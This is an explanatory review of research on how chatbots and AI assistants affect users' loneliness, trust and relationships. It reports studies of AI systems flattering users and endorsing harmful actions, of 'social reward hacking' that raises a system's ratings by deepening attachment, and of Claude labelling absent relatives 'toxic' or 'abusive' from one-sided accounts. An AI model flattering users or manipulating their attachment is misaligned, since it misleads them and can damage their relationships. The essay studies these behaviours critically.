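Much of the method would carry over to AI assistants. A company could start with a survey question about trust in people the user knows and write a codebook for rating an assistant's replies. One item might be whether the reply dismisses a friend because of a single complaint. A language model could apply the codebook, and the company could train its assistant to favour replies with better scores. It could then randomly assign users to the old or new version and ask them the original survey question some months later. This last step is important because a codebook can have gaps that its raters never notice.

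Jia and colleagues scored the posts rather than the change in their readers, which seems safer because software rewarded for raising users' reported trust could learn to manipulate them. Some formal methods try to remove that incentive.

The feeling thermometer is much less useful for assistants because it measures warmth towards a group, not trust in a person. Someone can feel very warmly towards their sister and still, with good reason, not trust her to repay a loan.

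Raters can also recognise an insult to Republicans without knowing anything about the reader's life, but they can't tell whether "your sister is manipulating you" is unfair without knowing about the sister. If she really is manipulating the user, an objective that always favoured the warmer reply would favour the wrong one. The stakes also differ, because a voter who feels two degrees too warm towards the other party loses very little, while a user who trusts an abusive partner too much could be in danger.

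## Trials of companion chatbots and human contact

Social media feeds mostly change what people think of strangers. A chatbot can also take a friend's place in a conversation. In December 2025, 31% of British adults who regularly used chatbots did so for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems or getting help with decisions, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

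American figures look much lower. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. But about half of Americans never use a chatbot, so 10% of all adults is about 20% of chatbot users. The British question was also broader. Young people are the heaviest users. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in five American adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots.

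*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most had used general-purpose products like ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a companion chatbot, meaning one built for friendship, romance or emotional support.

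Americans most often said that chatbots neither help nor hurt their own relationships, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). They were more pessimistic about lonely users. In a later Pew survey, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said they do more to help (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). Neither result is good evidence of what chatbots do, since people may not notice the effects of a technology. For example, most of the X users whose feeds researchers re-ranked didn't notice any effect.

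### Replacing friends or practising for them

The stimulation hypothesis, the rival to the displacement hypothesis, holds that companion chatbots can lead to more human contact. For example, a shy user might rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot, gain confidence and then have it with a person. Companion companies benefit from this idea. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* describes an implicit promise that their products will "train" people for real relationships.

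Both ideas are plausible, and in Kraut's studies the early internet seems to have had some of each effect. Both could also be true for different users, so a trial might find no average effect because two real, opposite effects cancel out.

Either process could change users' trust in other people. Someone who rehearses an apology with a chatbot and then makes it gives a friend the chance to respond well. If they instead take the same guilt to the chatbot every night and feel better, they never find out how the friend would have responded.

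### What happens when researchers assign the chatbot

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

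The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it, and less social. This second finding attracted most of the attention, although it is much weaker than the first.

The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use. Someone whose marriage is falling apart might chat more and also end the month lonelier, without the chatting causing the loneliness. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, thought this kind of explanation more likely, partly because people used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

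Ophir and colleagues also imagined a participant, Jonny, who uses the chatbot a lot and whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. He is still lonelier than most participants, so they argued that his heavy use would be associated with loneliness even though he got better. But the trial's analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so Jonny would count in the chatbot's favour, because he finished much less lonely than his starting score predicted. Adjusting for starting loneliness can't, however, account for events during the trial, such as a marriage that starts to fall apart in week two. Researchers would have to assign some people to heavy use to find out what it does.

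An early write-up also reported that participants were less lonely on average by the end of the trial. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so this doesn't show that the chatbot helped. As Ophir and colleagues pointed out, the trial's limits make it poor evidence of either safety or harm.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale with items such as "I feel I belong in my community") or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

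With about 77 people in each group, though, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of roughly d = 0.45 or more. Reliably detecting a small effect of d = 0.2 would have required nearly 400 people per group. So the result is evidence against a large change in three weeks, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

The groups differed in one respect. After one week and after two, chatbot users scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, support or company. By day 21 the difference had disappeared. A supporter of stimulation could read this as a growing desire for contact with other people. It could equally mean that Replika left people feeling needier, and none of the three questions was limited to human contact.

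Participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika also reported larger effects on their relationships with friends and family. Guingrich and Graziano treat this as a possible cause for concern, but the reported effects were mostly good. These participants' social health scores did not change accordingly. The researchers didn't assign anyone to see Replika as human, so a third factor, such as general enthusiasm for the product, could explain both answers. The same pattern also appeared, more weakly, among word-game players, apparently because some of them attributed a mind to the game.

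### Turning friendliness up and down

Kirk and colleagues changed how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They then added some multiple of it, λ, while the model was running:

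new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The model is very warm at λ = 1, unchanged at λ = 0, and cold and formal at λ = −1. A written instruction to be friendly would be hard to vary by precise amounts and easier for users to override.

Researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama, an open model made by Meta, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics. The trial's size makes its results much more precise than Guingrich and Graziano's.

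At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm version felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and became about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. All participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, and this decline was faster with the warmer versions. Attachment was strongest at about λ = 0.5, since the warmest version put some people off. The median model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28, and models had been getting warmer.

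None of this measurably affected people's social lives. Kirk and colleagues combined questions about loneliness and social connectedness into one score, and the difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.04 standard deviations. The plausible range was −0.02 to 0.10, which excludes even a small harm of 0.2 standard deviations. This is good evidence that making a chatbot warmer doesn't damage the average person's social life within a month.

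This result is not evidence that chatting itself is harmless, because the study had no group without a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compared the participants with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one conversation, but they didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

The choice of topic mattered slightly more. People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than people assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also relied on the chatbot more, meaning that they wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions or acted on its advice. The gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 by the fourth. This is the most direct experimental sign that discussing personal problems with a chatbot makes people want to do so again. The reliance questions did not cover whether people took fewer problems to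 their friends.

### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, by Li and colleagues, describes a Canadian trial that divided 296 first-semester university students into three groups for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to PsyPost, the researchers instructed Sam to listen actively, validate emotions and express care without judging, and students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with Sam or their peer.

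UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot, Sam, did no better than the journal. The improvement was about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, which is modest but impressive for a texting partner picked at random with no training in being supportive.

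Sam didn't make students lonelier than the journal did. It would do harm if students texted it instead of each other, but the trial did not test whether having Sam leads them to do that. Students who text a peer might also meet that person for lunch in week three, which no prompt can make possible with Sam.

The longest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), is a survey rather than a trial. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). At any given time, 26-30% were using chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

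Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. But they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected.

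Repeated surveys are better evidence than a single snapshot because they show which change came first, and these surveys also asked about events such as break-ups and moving house. Slower changes could still explain the pattern. For example, a fading friendship could lead someone to a chatbot in March and leave them isolated in July. Folk and Dunn called their analysis exploratory and urged caution, though Dunn sounded more confident in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, where she called the second half of the circle the more surprising and important part.

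### Loneliness is not distrust

None of these studies has trust in other people as a main result, though they are often cited as evidence about whether AI is weakening human relationships. The table lists what each one measured.

| Study | People | Length | Main measures of users' social lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and OpenAI trial | 981 | 4 weeks | Loneliness, contact with people |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 3 weeks | Loneliness, social health, perceived effect on relationships |
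| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Loneliness, social connectedness |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 296 | 2 weeks | Loneliness |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 | 12 months | Emotional isolation, social connection |

Kirk and colleagues came closest to measuring particular trust. They measured connectedness with the Lubben scale, which asks how many relatives and friends respondents can talk to about private matters or call on for help. But they combined the answers with loneliness into a single score, so they could have missed a fall in the number of people a user would confide in if that user also felt less lonely, as someone who gets nightly comfort from a chatbot might.

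The trials also involved little chatbot use. Ten minutes a day for three weeks is three and a half hours, and the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial chatted for about two and a half hours. So little use would probably not displace many friendships. By contrast, the villages in Java had had private television for about ten years when Olken surveyed them. The trials therefore make it unlikely that light use quickly harms most people's social lives, and they offer about as little support for the idea that it stimulates human contact. They don't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours a night for three years, and for ethical reasons researchers may never assign anyone to do that.

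### The case from a basic need

One argument for protecting human relationships doesn't depend on the trials' results. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, start from a psychological theory that people have basic needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, which is the experience of belonging and feeling socially connected. If people need relatedness, an assistant that leaves its users less connected is failing them, even if they enjoy every conversation.

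Developers usually try to make an AI system serve goals its user already has, and they use the user's ratings to check whether it does. Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with an AI system changes both the goals and the ratings. A user who has grown fond of an assistant may want more of its company and judge its advice more kindly. The system could then score well by increasing the user's attachment to it, which Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. Socioaffective alignment means considering how the user and the system influence each other when deciding whether the system is good for the user.

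The paper describes two ways in which an AI system could damage relationships. It could interfere directly, as chatbots have done by telling users to leave their wives. It could also be so undemanding that users lose the ability to compromise with people, who are less patient. People with poor relationships often become more attached to AI, so this damage could increase their attachment and lead to further damage.

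This gives a company a reason to go beyond non-interference, because an assistant that never criticises a user's friends might still leave the user with less need to see them. But the argument depends on whether an AI companion can meet the need for relatedness. Kirk and colleagues accept that it may in some ways, but the later trial gives some reason to doubt this, because people grew more attached to the chatbot while feeling less understood by it. The researcher Epley, quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that a chatbot can't give people the sense of being known by another person. Even so, the case for going beyond non-interference rests here on belonging, which, like warmth, is different from trust.

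### Users with nobody to turn to

The hardest objection to this approach concerns people who have no friends for a chatbot to displace. A widower who has outlived his friends gains nothing from an assistant that suggests calling one. If a companion chatbot makes his evenings more bearable, he has no human relationships for an assistant to protect by keeping him at a distance.

Some experimental evidence supports his view. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that AI companions eased loneliness as much as interacting with a person did, and more than other common technological remedies, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. UNIST, a South Korean university, describes a study in which a social chatbot appeared to reduce loneliness and anxiety, possibly with greater benefits for people who struggle with face-to-face interaction.

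De Freitas's result seems to contradict the Canadian trial, in which the stranger clearly helped more than the chatbot. Timing may explain part of the difference. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation but didn't improve their emotional health over the month. A chatbot could provide as much relief as a person on a single evening, but less than that person once they start to become a friend. For the widower, relief every evening might still be worth having.

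Evidence about the most isolated users is less encouraging but also weaker. People with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). But isolated people who were already unhappier may have been more likely to seek out companions. Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, surveyed 1,090 people in China and found that those who relied most on AI for emotional support and company received the least support in real life but, surprisingly, also reported the least need for it. This pattern is weak evidence because it would also appear if one set of answers had been scored backwards.

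De Freitas himself sees risks, and told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots aimed at the loneliest groups, such as the elderly and young men, would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

Whether people have someone to turn to also depends partly on trust. Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that chronically lonely people may distrust others more and be less motivated to approach them. Some isolated users may therefore know people who would help but wrongly assume that they wouldn't. An assistant might help such a user more by asking about a neighbour who once offered a lift than by offering another hour of sympathy. That question would not help someone whose neighbours really are unkind, and the assistant may not be able to tell which situation a user is in.

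The Canadian students benefited from texting with peers who were strangers, so they did not need an existing friend, but they did need researchers to find someone who had agreed to text back. An assistant could similarly help the widower find a local choir or a telephone befriending scheme, and keep him company in the meantime. None of these trials tested a chatbot built to do both. A company could offer one to a random half of its isolated users, and ask both groups a year later whom they would call if they fell ill.

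## Sycophantic assistants and satisfaction with friends and family

A sycophantic AI system affirms a user's views or conduct whether or not they deserve it. Sycophancy differs from warmth, since a friendly chatbot can still tell a user he behaved badly. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots did no measurable harm to people's social lives within a month, but this result doesn't show what sycophantic chatbots would do.

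Most early research on sycophancy looked at assistants that agree with a user's false beliefs, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A user can look that up, but not whether she treated her sister reasonably. If an assistant agrees that she did, she may not call her sister.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Stanford undergraduates kept telling the computer scientist Myra Cheng that their peers used AI for relationship advice and to draft break-up texts, according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026). Some said the AI quickly took their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models to see how common this was. *Science* published an expanded version of the paper in March 2026.

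Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a test question from someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model answered that this, "while unconventional", seemed to stem from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The models rarely told users outright that they were right, which may be why people have trouble recognising such answers as flattery.

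Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The human answers were mostly popular Reddit comments and advice from professional columnists.

The other two results need more careful interpretation. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the top verdict was that the poster had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, about as often as a random guess would. This number is usually compared with a human figure of 0%, but that figure is zero only because of how the researchers selected the posts. They also made the models answer with only a verdict, whereas a real user would get several paragraphs.

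The models also endorsed harmful or irresponsible actions, such as forging a manager's signature, in 47% of the replies that took an explicit stand. The median model took such a stand in about 1,400 of its replies to more than 6,000 statements, so it explicitly approved of the action in roughly a tenth of all cases. Other ways of counting also showed the models endorsing actions far more than people do, but human raters couldn't reliably tell tacit approval from neutrality.

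A user who turns to an assistant might otherwise have asked a friend, and friends flatter too. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made this objection in a letter to *Science*, and *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes both the letter and the reply. Cheng and her co-authors replied that paid online raters had given them similar results, but they accepted that nobody yet knows whether people close to the user would differ from AI more or less than strangers do. If a best friend would also have said the girlfriend was being unreasonable, asking an assistant instead makes less difference than the 49% figure suggests. However, the friend may know the girlfriend and have to keep seeing her, and so may be less quick to take the user's side.

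### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether sycophantic replies change what people intend to do. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users who had condemned them. People who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who read the other reply. They were also 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing something about themselves.

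In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight exchanges. The sycophantic version again made them feel more in the right (by 1.04 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). The Decoder reported that sycophancy reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve conflicts by up to 28%, which matches the result for imagined disputes. In people's own conflicts, the reduction was about 10%.

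Even the 10% is hard to interpret, because the study had no group that used a neutral chatbot or went without one. The researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The groups may therefore have differed because flattery made people less willing to apologise, because criticism made them more willing, or both.

The researchers also chose conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. The second experiment does establish that, within eight exchanges, people's view of their own quarrel moves towards whatever the AI tells them. A company should be about as worried by this if its assistant scolds users as if it flatters them. The imagined disputes are better evidence that sycophancy misleads people, because most Reddit readers had agreed on who was wrong,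 but the participants had no real relationship to lose. The researchers did not check who later apologised in either experiment.

The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's perspective. This suggests a fairly simple explanation, which is that people who spend eight exchanges on their own feelings stay focused on them afterward. A chatty, personal tone didn't change how people judged the dispute, so warmth wasn't responsible.

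People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rating it as more capable and as having more integrity. In the live experiment these ratings were 8% and 9% higher, and people said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. This last result is rather thin evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title, because people often want to repeat a pleasant experience without depending on it. It is more worrying that people described both chatbots as objective about equally often. A user who knows that a friend always takes her side can discount what the friend says, but she can't do that with an assistant she thinks is neutral.

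### A neutral version for comparison

Between January and April 2026, researchers ran five further studies with 3,075 American adults to test how sycophantic advice affects people's closest relationships. They preregistered all five, filing their plans before seeing the data, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards.

The researchers built three versions of a chatbot from a November 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They made the first version sycophantic with a written instruction. A neutral version was harder to build because language models tend to flatter users even without being asked. The researchers let the model draft a reply with no instruction about whose side to take, then had it remove any language that validated or affirmed the user. For the challenging version, they added to the neutral instructions a hidden opening exchange in which the user appeared to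 ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

The neutral version avoids the main problem in the earlier experiments. If people respond differently to the sycophantic version, it can't be because the other chatbot condemned them. But an ordinary assistant offers some encouragement, and removing all of it may have made the neutral version stiff.

In the first study, 228 people rated how important it was, when they needed advice, to get four things from either someone close to them or a chatbot: emotional support, support for their self-esteem, information and a sense of certainty. They mainly associated friends and family with emotional and esteem support. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version, and the sycophantic version gave more of both these kinds of support.

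In the third study, before talking to the assistant, 592 people named the person they would normally go to with their problem. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). The effect was small and about the same however close the two people were. Participants didn't then talk to the person they had named, so we don't know whether that conversation would have been harder than usual or whether they would have put it off.

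### Three weeks of advice

The fourth study is the most important because it lasted three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 people, chosen to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, to one of the three chatbot versions or to a group that received no AI. People with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each on a personal matter they picked from 16 prompts. Every prompt described something possibly unwise that the person had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. About 84% of the chatbot users completed all 12 conversations, and this rate did not differ significantly between the versions.

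By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap was wider among people whose chatbot did not flatter them (d = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the other group (d = 0.20).

People who used the sycophantic assistant did not spend less time with others, but they enjoyed seeing their friends slightly less. Their mood was no worse than with the other versions. In Java, by contrast, television took up hours that villagers had spent with each other.

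The trial's result on satisfaction is less secure than its result on advice. Before the trial, the researchers named four primary outcomes: preference for AI over human advice, feeling understood by other people, willingness to admit that one might be wrong, and an inflated view of oneself. Satisfaction with social life was one of many exploratory measures, and with that many, some will differ by chance. If participants' relationships were suffering, they should also have felt less understood by other people, but the researchers do not list such a drop among their main findings.

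The choice of prompts probably also made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers picked situations where unearned approval could be harmful because the versions would differ most there. A sycophantic assistant has few chances to do damage when someone asks for help with a wedding speech, for example. Choosing prompts this way is sensible for finding an effect, but the results are a poor estimate of its average size.

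These results don't show whether people would be better off without any chatbot, because the researchers tracked advice preferences and social satisfaction in weekly surveys, and the group without AI completed only the first and last surveys. The differences of 0.19 and 0.20 are therefore between kinds of AI. Talking to the neutral version might itself have made people more satisfied with their friends, perhaps because they had worked through a problem before seeing them. In that case, the sycophantic version could be worse than the neutral one but no worse than using no chatbot.

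The researchers argue that small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use assistants. They are right if the effects last and occur in typical conversations. Three weeks is too short to show whether dissatisfaction grows, levels off or fades, and the early harms of internet use in Pittsburgh mostly faded. Americans may also expect different things from their friends than people elsewhere do.

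GPT-4o is also old by now, though this matters less than usual because the researchers set the level of sycophancy themselves. Newer assistants could still have a stronger effect because they remember more about the user. In a separate test of several models, a stored profile of the user made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more prone to sycophantic agreement, though the size of the change varied a lot between models. An assistant that recorded whom its user trusts would need this kind of memory, and its developers would have to stop that memory from making it more agreeable.

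### When friends start to seem like hard work

The researchers' explanation is that sycophantic AI raises the standard people apply to each other. For example, a user tells an assistant about a bad day at work and feels understood within seconds, without having to explain who everyone in the office is, risk looking foolish or listen to anyone else's bad day in return. After enough of these conversations, she comes to expect the same from people. Her friend, who mixes up her two managers and then wants to talk about his own week, now seems less understanding than he did a month ago, even though he hasn't changed.

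If this is right, an assistant can weaken friendships without mentioning them. Non-interference would have to cover how easy the assistant is to talk to and how much it flatters users, as well as what it tells them about other people.

It is less clear that the user has lost any warranted trust. She may be right that talking to her friend takes more effort than talking to the assistant. But she may be wrong to conclude that he is therefore worse to confide in. He might be the only one of the two who would notice that she has complained about the same manager since March.

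The evidence for this explanation has gaps. The researchers measured expected effort after one conversation and satisfaction after three weeks, in different people. Checking whether the participants who felt best understood by the AI were also the least satisfied with their friends can't fully resolve this, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's style but not how understood people felt. People who already felt that their friends misunderstood them may have been more grateful for the AI.

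Bad advice could also have caused the dissatisfaction. The sycophantic version gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Suppose it assures a man that he has every right not to help his brother move house, and he refuses. If he enjoys dinner with his brother less the following week, his standards may have nothing to do with it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit this explanation well, because people who feel more in the right and apologise less are likely to have worse evenings with their friends.

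If sycophantic assistants make people less satisfied with friends and family by giving bad advice, a company can fix the problem by training its assistant to consider the other person's side. But if the cause is that assistants raise people's standards for conversation, even one that gives excellent advice could do harm by being so easy to talk to. Experimenters could tell these explanations apart by giving everyone the same recommendation, such as "help your brother", and varying only how much affirmation comes with it.

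The preference for AI advice is the closest any trial so far has come to measuring particular trust, because it concerns whom people are willing to rely on in a specific matter. But it compares AI with friends, so the gap can narrow because people rely on AI more, even if they don't rely on friends any less.

People also like being flattered. In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three versions for a few turns each, without knowing which was which. 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, whereas about a third would have if they had chosen at random. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version tended to say it was the most objective. Letting users pick their assistant's personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

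### The case for friction

The social psychologist Anat Perry sees a drawback in assistants that are easier to talk to than friends. Her commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), which *Science* published alongside the article by Cheng and colleagues, defends the discomfort of dealing with people who disagree with us or don't like what we did. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she argued that this discomfort is feedback. A person who tells a cruel joke and sees his friends wince learns from their reaction, but an assistant that calls the joke hilarious gives him distorted feedback. She thinks that people who get enough of it will become worse at dealing with each other.

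In *Against frictionless AI*, the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) agree with Perry about feedback and also think that effort is part of what gives relationships their value. Friends build a shared history by compromising, listening when they would rather talk and turning up when it is inconvenient. Someone who has spent an easy and pleasant year with an assistant has no such history with it, because the assistant never had to give anything up to be there.

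They also argue that loneliness can be useful because, like hunger or pain, it signals that something needs attention. It may lead someone to accept an invitation or call a friend after months of silence, and a chatbot that eases the feeling may also remove the reason to call. The three-week trial found no evidence of this, as people with the sycophantic version spent as much time with others as before. However, its participants were not especially lonely, and they had only four conversations a week with the chatbot.

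Zohar and colleagues address the objection that washing machines also reduce effort, and nobody wants to go back to washing clothes by hand. They answer that a washing machine removes drudgery that taught people little, whereas AI also removes effort that did some good. The distinction is fair, but it leaves open which parts of friendship are drudgery. Repeating a story because a friend wasn't listening, for example, seems more like drudgery than a way of building a shared history.

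Zohar and colleagues also have stronger evidence for work than for friendship. Experiments have found that people learn more when they struggle with material and find tasks more meaningful when the tasks take some effort, though too much effort has the opposite effect. Zohar and colleagues extend this to relationships largely by analogy. The analogy is plausible for an ordinary quarrel between friends who make up afterwards, but not for a friend who belittles someone every week, because the person learns nothing from it except to avoid that friend.

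Avoiding friction may also keep people afraid of it. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a safety behaviour is something an anxious person does to escape distress. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, a comparison of how learners seek help from people and from AI, applies this idea to learners who always ask AI instead of an instructor, warning that they never find out that criticism is bearable and so stay anxious. Likewise, someone who tells only an assistant that she has lost her job may go on fearing her friends' judgment, even if the assistant has always spoken well of them.

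Neither Perry's argument nor Zohar's implies that everyone should avoid AI support. Zohar and colleagues think it would be cruel to deny it to an 85-year-old widow without family or friends. They worry much more about adolescents, who are still learning how to form relationships and would be harmed more by an assistant that always agrees. This suggests that an assistant should treat isolated older people and adolescents differently, though it would first have to work out which it is talking to.

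### Sparing friends the burden

The friction argument focuses on the person seeking support, but easier support could also protect friendships by putting less strain on the friend who provides it. Someone going through a divorce may need to tell the same story forty times, and a friend who has heard it thirty times may dread the next call. If an assistant hears the rest, the friend has more free evenings, and the two of them can talk about something else when they meet.

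This argument is untested, because none of these studies surveyed the friends. The three-week trial isn't evidence against it, because the sycophantic and neutral versions both listened to people's problems and so would have spared users' friends about equally. The difference in satisfaction between the versions must come from something else. To test the argument, researchers would have to compare people who have an assistant with people who don't, and ask the people both groups normally confide in how the past month had been.

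The answer may depend on what the friend loses. Being asked for help is tiring, but it also shows people that someone trusts them, and many friendships become close because one person once badly needed the other. A friend who hears only good news might be spared the effort of helping but feel unimportant. Someone who has already talked to a friend about their divorce many times is probably doing the friend a favour by talking to an assistant instead. But if they tell only the assistant from the start, the friend has to learn about the divorce from someone else.

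## Assistants that judge people they have heard about from one side

In the experiments on sycophancy, researchers built the flattering chatbots themselves, so the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant turns users against people it has only heard about. Real conversations could show this, but they are private, so for *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues had AI models read 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

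### Reading conversations without opening them

A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales and described what happened in them. Software then clustered similar descriptions, and a model summarised each cluster with quotations that were typical but not word for word. The researchers worked from these summaries and did not look at any user's conversation without permission.

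The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, the assistant leads the user to believe something false. In value judgment distortion, the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong. In action distortion, the user leaves personal decisions, or the wording of personal messages, to the assistant. Anthropic gives an example that could involve all three. A user asks whether their partner is manipulative, and the assistant confirms it without question, tells the user to put self-protection before communication, and drafts a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged.

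A transcript rarely shows whether the partner was manipulative or what the user values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this with a doctor's power over a patient. Because the doctor explains the illness and controls the prescriptions, she could mislead the patient, but she may never do so. They counted a distortion as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me".

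| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of actual distortion can be more common than severe potential for distortion because the researchers also looked for those signs in moderate cases. The researchers probably missed many cases of actual distortion, since a user who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell Claude. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as severe is an error of only one level.

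The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle.

### "Toxic", "narcissistic", "abusive"

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs about what other people thought and felt, and its moral judgments were most often about people in the user's life. In one cluster of conversations about marriages, Claude diagnosed spouses "based solely on one-sided accounts", with phrases such as "textbook abuse" and "100% certain". When users added context or admitted to mixed feelings, Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were minimising abuse.

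If an assistant treats a user's complaint about someone as evidence of abuse, and also treats the user's doubts about that complaint as evidence of abuse, then nothing the user types can count against its judgement. Reading doubts this way isn't foolish, because victims often do minimise abuse.

Claude sometimes claimed to know the minds of people it had never heard from. In a cluster of conversations about families, it called parents and other relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users that they "don't owe them anything". Many of these users made major decisions about confronting relatives or cutting them off. In a similar cluster about colleagues, some users resigned. Claude could also err by being too positive, as when it assured some users that a person they were attracted to loved them, based on glances, emoji and the timing of texts.

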